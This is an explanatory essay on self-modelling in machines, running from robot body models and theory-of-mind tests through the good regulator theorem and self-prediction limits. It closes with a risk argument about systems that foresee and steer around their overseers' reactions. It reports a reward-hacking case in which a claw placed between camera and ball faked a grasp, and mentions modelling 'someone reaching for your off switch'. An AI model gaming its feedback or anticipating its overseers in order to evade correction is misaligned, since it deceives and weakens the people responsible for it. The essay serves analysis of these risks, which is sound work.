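# Self-modelling in AI systems: machines that model their own minds and the minds of others

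## What a self-model is and where the idea comes from

A robot arm that can predict where its hand will be after a motor command has a self-model, a representation of itself that it uses to predict or control what it does. Engineers usually supply this representation by measuring the links and joints and writing out the equations of motion. Since 2006, roboticists have also built machines that learn it from their own movements. Several of these machines came from Hod Lipson, who runs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University and thinks the same method could one day extend from a machine's body to its thinking. Much of the recent work on self-models concerns language models, which have no body.

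In January 2019, Lipson and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski presented a robot arm that learned a model of itself. The arm had four degrees of freedom, meaning it could move in four independent ways. According to the university's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm first moved at random and recorded about a thousand trajectories of a hundred points each. A neural network then learned from these records how the arm's commands related to its movements. The network started with no information about the arm's shape or about physics, but after training it could predict movements that the arm had never made.

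If *s* is the present state of the body and *a* is a command, the self-model is a function *f* that predicts the next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). To look further ahead, the machine puts *s′* back into *f* with the next command, and can repeat this for any number of steps. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, trained simulated walking robots inside such a loop. The controller chose an action, the self-model predicted the result, and the controller chose again, without any contact with the original simulator. Errors carry over from each prediction to the next, so a self-model that is very accurate for the next tenth of a second may be useless for predicting the next minute.

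A machine can be competent without a self-model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward by trial and error, knowledge of the body and knowledge of the task end up mixed in a single statistical model. A robot that has learned to walk this way may be unable to predict what would happen if it jumped. Self-modelling keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate, so the machine can reuse what it has learned about its body when the task changes.

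Self-models also differ in what they predict. The 2019 arm predicted the position of its hand. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) built a network that predicts whether the robot's body would occupy any given point in space, for any set of joint angles. This is more useful in a crowded room, where the elbow can hit something even when the hand is clear.

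### What there is to model

The general idea is much older than these robots. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, set it out in his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. He calls an object A* a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. By this definition, something is a model only for a particular user and a particular range of questions, and it can be better or worse.

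Minsky then applied this to a creature whose model of the world includes a model of itself. He thought a person's self-model falls roughly into two parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. He also expected a highly intelligent creature to have a special model of its own problem-solving. Planning means breaking up a problem and deciding where to direct effort, and a machine cannot do that without some representation of its own goals and resources. He doubted that anything much simpler would help in analysing other creatures of the same kind, so he was very early in connecting knowledge of one's own mind with knowledge of other minds.

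A machine might model four things: its body, its surroundings, its own mind and other minds. A body model predicts, for example, where the machine's elbow will be, and a model of the surroundings predicts where a cup will roll if something knocks it. A cognitive self-model represents the system's own knowledge, reasoning, dispositions or internal states. It can predict whether the system is likely to get a given sum right, or what the system would do if someone made it a certain offer. A model of another mind can predict where a person will look for her keys. Only the body model and the cognitive self-model are self-models in the strict sense.

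Minsky argued that a machine can contain a model of itself without needing a model of that model, and so on for ever. The internal model can be a simplified one, he said, and even a complete one involves no paradox, because a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) can print out a full description of itself and still carry out other computations. But no machine can analyse each of its own steps at the moment it takes it, because it would never get past the first.

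A body model is far from a cognitive self-model, and researchers have proposed several stages between them. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) starts with systems that track only their task. The next stages add private calibration of the body, then persistent identifiers that link one episode to another, and finally a narrative in which the system represents its own states, capabilities and history. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, use a coarser division. Their "minimal self" is a sense of owning one's body and causing one's actions. The "extended self" adds memory over time, a life story and an understanding of other people. They note that the minimal self does not need the capacity to reflect on itself.

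### Lipson's hypothesis

Lipson made a bolder claim in *Curious About Consciousness?*, a 2019 interview in Quanta Magazine. He said that a system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree, and that the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it looks. For Lipson, "Why am I here?" is the same question as "Where is my hand going to move?", asked over a longer time horizon, although people expect a robot to wake up suddenly and ask the first one.

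The definition is attractive because it makes self-awareness measurable. Researchers can compare the learned model with the one an engineer would have coded by hand and measure any shortfall in centimetres. Lipson granted that philosophers may mean something else by self-awareness. As a definition, it can be more or less useful but not false. It also sets no threshold, so anyone arguing that self-modelling brings a sudden step in capability or risk needs other grounds for the claim.

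However, predicting further ahead would not by itself let the arm's self-model represent the arm's purposes or reasoning. Its prediction for a year from now would still be a set of joint angles. To represent purposes and reasoning, the model would need to include them in the state *s*.

Lipson thinks the change is smaller than it looks. His lab had other projects aimed at modelling "the cognitive process", and when the interviewer asked whether the two paths would converge, he replied, "I think it's all the same thing." He called this a hypothesis, and he called the belief that it will eventually reach human-level cognition "completely a leap of faith". The generality of the method supports his view. By his account, the lab took tools that other people had built for learning about the outside world and applied them to the robot itself, and this approach doesn't require joint angles as the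 input.

But the recipe requires something to check the predictions against. The arm had a record of where its hand had really gone. A system learning a model of its own reasoning needs a comparable record of what reasoning took place, and it is far less obvious where that would come from. Lipson's later claims are modest. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", and the kind his robot had shown "trivial compared to that of humans". Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) also note the gap between present robots and the cognition of living beings in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*.

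### Other minds and the false-belief task

The ability to model other minds is usually called "theory of mind", a term that comes from work with a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he attributes mental states to himself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because the system of inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. In the first test she chose correctly 21 times out of 24.

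Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah saw what the person wanted and what he knew. They conceded that the first experiment could not settle the question, because Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, or picked what she would have done herself. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that this research had made no substantial progress in showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". The same problem arises in every test of a machine, because a right answer about a mind may come from knowledge of how such scenes usually go.

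Psychologists working with children solved part of this problem by looking for a case in which knowledge of the world gives the wrong answer. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner into what became known as the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

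The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is no longer there. A child who goes by the marble's real position will say the box. Leslie (2000) explains that to answer correctly, the child has to take account of both Sally's desire for the marble and her false belief about where it is. Children can do this by about age four, according to studies cited in Leslie (1994). Any test with this structure is called a false-belief task.

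Failing the Sally-Anne task is harder to interpret than passing it, because the story itself is difficult to follow. Debbie Zaitchik therefore introduced a control in 1990, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball is in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief was, but the question isn't about what anyone believes. Someone who fails both tasks may have a difficulty that isn't specific to understanding minds.

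### Metacognition, introspection and consciousness

Premack and Woodruff's definition covers one's own mental states as well as other people's, but research on self-knowledge has mostly used two other names. One is metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student monitors her thinking when she notices that she hasn't understood a paragraph, and controls it when she rereads the paragraph. In 1979 the psychologist John Flavell described metacognition as four interacting parts: knowledge about thinking, passing experiences such as the feeling of being stuck, goals, and strategies. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which formalizes Flavell's account for language models, suggests that part of a machine's knowledge about thinking could take the form of a learned self-model of its usual performance.

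Writers on AI use the word "metacognition" loosely. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds no clear definition of it for language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people apply it to anything from a confidence score to a model's comments on its own output. The second paper offers useful questions for each finding, namely what the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result changes what the system does next. The last question matters because a confidence score that changes nothing is only half of metacognition.

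Introspection is narrower than self-modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives minimal conditions on which most philosophers agree: the process must produce judgments only about one's own mind, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Someone who sees an angry face in the mirror and concludes that he is angry has learned something about his mind, but he has not introspected. Many philosophers add that the judgment must depend causally on a state that was already there, and this condition matters most for machines. Suppose a language model outputs a statement that it is poor at long multiplication. Even if the statement is true, the model may produce it only because its training text contained many remarks about the arithmetic of language models. The statement would then fail the causal condition, because it would not depend on the model's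 own state.

People are wrong about the causes of their own choices more often than they suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers explained why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers denied this when the researchers suggested it. A plausible account of oneself that does not come from the process it describes is called a confabulation, and it can look exactly like introspection to an observer.

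These abilities are distinct from consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience. We can measure a self-model by its prediction error without taking a view on experience: if the hand lands sixteen centimetres from the predicted point, where four is normal, the body model is wrong. There is no agreed measure of experience, and some researchers hold that only biological systems can have it. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same distinction. It predicts that any superintelligence would be extremely good at modelling itself and guesses, by its own admission, that it could be so without experience. Self-modelling and experience might still turn out to be linked. Minsky had already argued that a machine's firm conviction that it is conscious would tell us only about its model of itself.

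### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with each input, whereas the weights, a much larger set of numbers fixed by training, normally stay the same throughout a conversation.

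Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean a language model's activations. Anyone with access to the model can record all of them and overwrite some of them during a computation. Nobody can do this to a person with similar precision. Experimenters therefore do have the record of a machine's reasoning that seemed to be missing, though the model itself may not be able to use it.

Training has two main stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text, from enormous quantities of it. Since people wrote most of that text, tracking what a writer or character believes and wants helps the model predict it. A base model has no fixed character of its own and will continue any kind of text, whether a sermon or a recipe. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards for good ones to turn it into an assistant that answers questions in a fairly constant character.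 According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from this second stage. Post-training also shapes what the assistant says about itself. The developer may have trained it to say "I have no feelings" or "I find this fascinating", so fluent self-description is weak evidence for or against its having feelings.

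Newer models also write out reasoning before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes these "reasoning" models as generating and comparing several outcomes before they select one. The reasoning is made of ordinary tokens, and the model computes each new token from the text so far, so it can use its earlier steps and correct them. This gives it a simple means of monitoring and control. But the text is distinct from the computation that produced it, and can leave out whatever in the activations decided the answer.

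Lipson told Quanta Magazine that he works with robots partly because a robot has a boundary where one can draw the self. In a language model, the self could be the weights, the activations in one running conversation, or the assistant character that post-training produced. If a model predicts that it would refuse a certain request, the prediction is about how the assistant behaves across many conversations, and an experimenter can check it by making the request. A report that it is thinking about bread is about its current activations, so the experimenter has to look inside the model to check it.

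## What theory says about modelling one's own mind and other minds

Lipson's lab gave robots self-models because such models are useful, but their usefulness doesn't show that a capable machine must have one. The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that regulates well must model what it regulates. They thought that the brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

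### The good regulator theorem

A regulator acts to keep an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's action and *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*) the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal when the entropy of the outcome, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is as low as possible, which roughly means that the outcome varies as little as it can. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

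The proof is short. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes, it is not optimal. Always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and so lower its entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets the most common outcome five times in six, with an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always took the action that leads to that outcome, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator may still randomise between actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. They admit that these are optimal without being models, so their paper's title is too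 strong even on their own terms.

They call the function *h* a model, and most of the criticism is about that word. As Harwood points out, *h* may give the same action in every state, and nobody would call such a regulator a model. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system perfectly. A regulator that only copies what it observes would then count as a model without reconstructing anything. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

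Wentworth also offers a repair, in which the regulator receives information in two parts and must store whatever it needs from the first until the second arrives. It stores as little as it can. The second part determines which task it will face, and the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the regulator ought to believe would matter for at least one of them. The regulator is in roughly the position of a taxi driver who learns the streets before she knows where any passenger is going. An optimal regulator must then store exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system after the first part, which is a model in the ordinary sense of the word.

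Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that pursue goals with many steps. They consider an agent whose chance of success, on any goal with up to *n* steps, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For an event with a probability of one half, and an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The method gives the agent either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues, because the choice is evidence of which is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that neither this method nor any other can estimate these probabilities from the choices of agents that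 pursue only immediate results.

Their proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent must have predictive internal states to perform well on average across structured families of prediction tasks.

Richens and colleagues recover the probability of the next state given the present state and an action, which is a probabilistic version of what the robot arm's function *f* predicted. If the state includes the machine's own body, a sufficiently general agent must have the information that a body model would contain. The same reasoning doesn't show that the agent must have a cognitive self-model, because the environment that the theorem describes doesn't include how the agent chooses its actions.

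*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment, including a system that regulates itself, as an animal does with its body temperature. However, the model belongs partly to the observer and may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can credit it only with a belief that never changes. The attribution is informative for a detective, whose state changes with each clue. None of these theorems shows that a system needs a cognitive self-model.

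### Why a machine cannot fully predict itself

Any self-model has to be smaller than the machine that contains it. A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. If it sets aside *m* of those bits for a self-model, the self-model has only 2ᵐ states, so it must compress, representing many different states of the whole machine in the same way. A full simulation would also have to include itself, and so on without end. Minsky avoided this regress by allowing the model to be simplified. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* states the general principle that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part.

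Another limit would apply even with unlimited memory. Suppose a machine has one minute in which to press a button or leave it alone. Its program first runs its self-model on the question "Will I press the button?" If the answer is yes, the machine leaves the button alone, and if the answer is no, it presses the button, so either answer is wrong. If the minute runs out before the self-model produces an answer, it has failed to predict anything. A more detailed self-model would not help, because the program would still do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

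The general form of this argument goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, and *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) applies it to systems that inspect themselves. To apply it to prediction, let *g*(*m*, *k*) be the answer that predictor *k* gives about case *m*, and let δ now be a rule that turns every answer into a different one. Define a behaviour *u* by *u*(*m*) = δ(*g*(*m*, *m*)). If some predictor *k* were right about *u* in every case, then *u*(*m*) would equal *g*(*m*, *k*) for every *m*. Setting *m* = *k* gives *g*(*k*, *k*) = δ(*g*(*k*, *k*)), which is impossible because δ changes every answer. In the button example, δ swaps yes and no.

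David Wolpert proved a general limit on what physical devices can predict. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) builds on this result with a controller that reads the prediction for an experiment and then chooses a setting that makes the experiment record the opposite bit.

The limit applies only to a machine that receives the prediction and acts against it. An outside observer can run a copy of the machine's self-model, see the answer "yes" and, by keeping quiet about it, correctly predict that the machine won't press the button. Here an outsider is better placed to predict the machine than the machine itself is.

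Most behaviour isn't contrary in this way. A language model may predict that it would refuse a request and then refuse it, and the prediction stays true when the model takes it into account. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point. Even the contrary machine has one if it can predict in probabilities and toss a coin. If predicting that it will press the button with probability *p* makes it press with probability 1 − *p*, then the prediction *p* = ½ is correct.

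### How a program can obtain its own description

The counting argument concerns a machine's full state, which changes from moment to moment. Its program is usually fixed, and Minsky noted that a program can print a full description of itself. How it can do this isn't obvious, because a program that contained its own text in quotation marks would also have to contain the quotation, the quotation of the quotation, and so on.

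Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem provides a way round this. Each program has a number, and φₙ is the function that program *n* computes. If *h* is any computable rule that assigns a program number to each program number, then for some *n* the programs *n* and *h*(*n*) compute the same function, so φₕ₍ₙ₎ = φₙ. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), Noson Yanofsky uses this theorem to derive a program that outputs its own number for every input *x*, so that φₙ(*x*) = *n*.

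*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) explains how a machine can print its own description, using an example with two parts, Alice and Bob. Alice only prints a description of Bob. Bob takes the description of any machine, works out the description of a second machine that would print it, and joins the two. When Alice runs first, Bob receives his own description. The machine that would print this description is Alice, so Bob's output describes the whole machine, Alice and Bob. The machine doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, because it stores only Bob's description and reconstructs Alice's.

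A program that has its own description can simulate itself as well as print the description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine, which they see as the formal core of introspection. In present language models they find only "quasi-introspection", meaning behaviour such as self-monitoring without complete access to the model's own structure. They add that Kleene's theorem alone does not establish this conclusion. The theorem proves that self-describing programs exist, but does not settle whether training ever produces one.

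A machine with a complete description of itself may still be unable to predict some of what it will do because, as Svozil notes, no general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* borrows a distinction from the mathematician John von Neumann between a description given to a system from outside and one the system obtains by inspecting itself. It holds that self-inspection cannot in general provide a complete description. A developer could give a language model a file of its own weights, but the model would then have that information from outside, as it might have another model's weights.

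### Rival accounts of self-knowledge

People know a good deal about their own minds without knowing how those minds work. A woman can know that she wants coffee, for example, while knowing nothing about her neurons. Philosophers say that she has privileged access if she can know her own states in a way that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Privileged access can be inaccurate, and an observer may sometimes do better. Having more evidence about herself, simply because she has spent more time in her own company than anyone else has, does not count as privileged access. For a machine, one has to specify which evidence the observer shares. An experimenter who has recorded every activation could in principle compute anything the model computes, so the useful comparison is with an observer who knows only how the model behaves. Researchers have run this comparison on language models.

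Inner-sense theories give the strongest form of privileged access. In 1968, the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed a very simple mechanism that takes a belief, such as "it is raining", and produces the further belief "I believe that it is raining". This mechanism needs no knowledge of other people, so the theory predicts that self-knowledge and theory of mind can each exist without the other. A machine could, for example, monitor its own states very well but be unable to tell what anyone else is thinking.

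Higher-order thought theory is mainly about what makes a mental state conscious. *I in an other's eye* (Dix, 2017) summarises David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious when it causes a thought that one is in that state. This leaves fairly open how the thought arises. But thinking "I am angry" requires a concept of anger, and the same concept serves for "she is angry". The abilities to attribute mental states to oneself and to others should therefore share their concepts and develop together to that extent, though someone could still know far more about her own anger than about other people's.

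Simulation theory holds that people predict others by asking how they would behave in the other person's place, with that person's beliefs and desires (Cuzzolin, 2026, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*). In the version that Alvin Goldman defends, a person runs her own decision-making on pretend inputs, recognises the result by introspection, and attributes it to someone else. Self-knowledge should then come before theory of mind, and losing self-knowledge should damage theory of mind. The theory also predicts a typical error, in which the simulator uses her own knowledge in place of the other person's. A child who says that Sally will look in the box may have used her own belief about the marble instead of Sally's. Cuzzolin recommends that machines start with simulation, using their own thinking to predict another agent when they have no evidence about it.

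The main rival account of how we understand others, "theory-theory", holds that people rely on general knowledge of how minds work, much as they rely on knowledge of how objects fall. Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own beliefs and intentions by the same kind of interpretation they use on others. They have richer material in their own case, including inner speech, images and feelings, but they never have direct access to the beliefs and intentions themselves. Carruthers therefore expects this kind of self-knowledge to develop and fail together with theory of mind. He also expects people to confabulate whenever the material is misleading, as it was for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

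Some of the evidence from children favours Carruthers. In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to hold pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds wrongly said pencils, and those who did also tended to get another child's belief wrong. Defenders of inner sense reply that the question concerns a past belief, so it tests memory, not knowledge of present states. They can also point out that monkeys decline difficult trials in perception tests, apparently because they are uncertain, although nobody has shown that monkeys understand false beliefs. Carruthers answers that uncertainty can guide an animal's choice without the animal representing itself as uncertain. His reply applies equally to a machine that hands over hard cases when its confidence score is low.

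Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, proposes that the brain controls attention with a simplified model of it, the attention schema, just as it controls an arm with a simplified model of the arm. He uses "attention" to mean the process by which some signals outcompete others and receive deeper processing. The schema leaves out the neurons and represents attention as something like an inner grasp of things, which on his theory is why people are sure that they have awareness. On his theory, the same machinery also represents what other people attend to, so the ability to model one's own attention and the ability to model other people's should increase together, and damage to one should affect the other.

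Graziano's argument relies on the principle that a controller needs a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby did not prove this in any strong sense, so the claim that an attention schema helps needs evidence. To test it, researchers have built small networks with and without one.

### Starting with other minds

Dix goes further than Carruthers and reverses the usual order, arguing that understanding other minds comes before understanding one's own. Most theories, he argues, assume that knowing oneself is easy, but experts find it very hard to put their own ways of thinking into words. He also doubts that evolution could have produced self-knowledge directly, because each small step would have needed some advantage at the time. Understanding others has an obvious advantage, and doing it well includes understanding what they think of you. An animal that can do this already represents itself,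 as an object in someone else's mind. Dix therefore regards the sense of self as a by-product of social life. He concedes that studies of children show at the very least that the two kinds of understanding develop at the same time, which does not show that understanding others comes first.

Dix suggests that people building machines start with systems that interpret other agents' intentions, and especially those agents' models of other agents, in the hope that self-knowledge will follow. Lipson's programme reverses this order, with the machine modelling its own body first, then its own mind, and then other minds. Language models are closer to Dix's order, since they are trained to predict other people's writing before post-training gives them a character. But by Dix's argument, this training would lead to a self-model only if it included predicting what people think of the language model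 itself.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Thinking about what someone thinks of you means putting one belief inside another. Dix takes his example from a 1970s pop song, whose video shows a singer across the street from a launderette and his girlfriend inside it with another man.

- First order: the singer knows that she is seeing someone else.
- Second order: she catches his reflection in the chrome rim of a washing machine, so she knows that he knows.
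- Third order: he saw her notice him, so he knows that she knows that he knows.

She has missed this last step, so a viewer who attributed a fourth order to her would be wrong. The numbers here are counts of the mental states a viewer has to attribute, and by this count the Sally-Anne task is first-order. Dix counts from inside the story, so his numbers are one lower. He observes that the chain is very hard to follow in the song's lyrics but much easier when acted out.

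Economists use a simple formal model of how people reason about each other, called level-*k* reasoning. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects an average of 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Level *k* gives 50 × (⅔)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* rises. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, most players' first choices fitted one or two steps of reasoning. Each extra level takes only one more multiplication, because a level-*k* player considers only one kind of opponent.

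Real agents are unsure what other agents are thinking, and this makes deeply nested models hard to compute. The standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state *s*, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and uses them to plan. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to *interactive* POMDPs, in which the unknown state includes the other agent's mind. A level-0 belief assigns probabilities to states of the world. A level-1 belief assigns them to combinations of a world state and a level-0 model of the other agent, and each higher level uses models from the level below in the same way. To predict the other agent, the planner has to solve that agent's planning problem for every model it considers possible,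 and each of those problems contains further planning problems. With *M* candidate models at each level, the work at level *l* grows roughly as *Mˡ*. Ten candidates mean about ten planning problems at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3.

Cutting the chain off at some level saves work but builds in a mistake: if two level-2 agents meet, each wrongly takes the other for level 1. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to remove this mistake rather than move it up a level. Standard theory treats an agent as separate from the world it predicts, but their agents use a single model to predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such an agent can learn to predict correctly if the possibilities it started with include the true world, with the other agents in it.

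This condition is hard to meet because the other agents are just as complex as the one predicting them, and are predicting it in return. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by using a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false, as the machine with the button could have done. The researchers show that the resulting agents predict one another consistently and have infinite-order theory of mind. These agents are an ideal standard that no real computer could run, because they begin by considering every computable universe.

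Here a cognitive self-model has a use that the good regulator theorem could not establish. When others predict an agent's behaviour, the agent needs to know what they would predict. Its self-model also helps it predict them if they resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Classical game theory recommends defection because each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that predicts itself along with its copy can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to act on such evidence, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. The prediction itself is sound as long as the agents are alike, as two instances of one language model might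 be. To predict a person whose mind works differently, the agent would need a separate model.

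## The argument that self-modelling is a threshold in risk

A machine that can predict how people will respond to it can use the prediction to serve them better or to mislead them. Some writers fear that self-modelling will bring this ability suddenly, and a sudden increase in risk with it. No single author sets out the whole argument. Its parts lie scattered through interviews with roboticists, a philosopher's book and papers on AI safety, and together they amount to five premises:

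1. What learns a model of a body can learn a model of a mind.
2. Modelling oneself and modelling others draw on shared machinery.
3. A system that can do both can foresee how its overseers will react to its conduct, and can choose its conduct accordingly.
4. A system that models its own internal states can steer or change them.
5. The resulting change in capability and risk is a step, not a slope.

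The threshold claim, that self-modelling brings a step change in capability and risk, depends on premise 5. Without it, the argument supports only a general worry about self-modelling, because the other four premises could all be true while the risk grew gradually.

### From a robot's body to other minds

Kwiatkowski and Lipson said when they presented their robot arm in 2019 that self-awareness would make machines more resilient but also "implies some loss of control". Evarts reports that they called it a powerful technology that people should handle with care, but they did not explain how control would be lost. Lipson had made a similar point in 2010, in Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness*. He said that the less people can foresee, the more machines will have to adapt and make decisions on their own. Neither remark describes a robot that resists its operators. On a modest reading,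 the loss of control mentioned in 2019 is that engineers know what is in a self-model they have coded by hand, but not what is in one that a robot learns for itself and revises after damage.

Premise 1 is Lipson's hypothesis that modelling the body and modelling the mind are the same thing. His group had already tried it on a very small scale. Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* describes a robot that he and Juan Zagal built with two controllers. The first earned rewards for chasing blue dots of light and avoiding red ones, and the second supervised it and learned to model its behaviour and success. When the researchers reversed the rewards, the second controller filtered the sensor data so that red dots looked blue and blue dots looked red. The robot adapted after four to ten physical trials, where the usual evolutionary methods would have taken thousands.

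This machine modelled a process that chooses actions, not only a set of joints, but the process was very simple. Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont who had worked with Lipson, asked at the time whether the approach would still produce a good self-model in a robot with many more parts. A learned model would be strong evidence for premise 1 if it predicted the choices of a much larger system from records of that system's internal processing, and did so better than a model that had seen only the system's past behaviour. The premise would be doubtful if such models stopped working as systems grew.

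That would matter less than it might seem, because a language model has no body to start from. If language models acquire cognitive self-models at all, they do so in some other way, and the rest of the argument applies to them without premise 1.

Bongard also gave a vivid version of premise 2. *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) quotes him as saying that a robot able to model itself with little computation could model much else besides, including other robots, cars or "someone reaching for your off switch". His remark concerns the modelling method, which may also work on other things that move, including people. Lipson's group had tried something similar with a robot that watched another robot wheel erratically towards a light. The observer learned to predict the path well enough to work out where to place a trap. Lipson told Scientific American that this was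 "basically mind reading", although a robot can predict another's path without attributing to it a wish to reach the light.

Premise 2, that a system uses the same parts to know itself and to know others, is a stronger claim than Bongard's. Carruthers, Goldman and Graziano all expect some sharing of this kind in people, for different reasons, but on Nichols and Stich's inner-sense theory, either ability can exist without the other. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, arranges the relevant abilities in a progression from self-knowledge, through a model of the world and theory of mind, to situational awareness, which is an AI model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. This order is convenient for classifying the abilities, but the survey doesn't establish that each one produces the next.

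Researchers could test the premise by disabling the parts of a network that it uses to predict itself. If it uses the same parts to predict others, those predictions should get worse too, and by more than its performance on unrelated tasks. Researchers could also train one ability and check whether the other improves. If the two abilities are separate, a system could still have both, which is all premise 3 requires. Shared parts matter mainly for forecasting, because they would make progress in self-modelling an early sign of progress in modelling people.

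### Foreseeing how overseers will react

A system can exploit its overseers' mistakes without having any model of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that researchers trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. Trial and error is enough to explain this, and the system needed no information about who was watching or why the trick worked.

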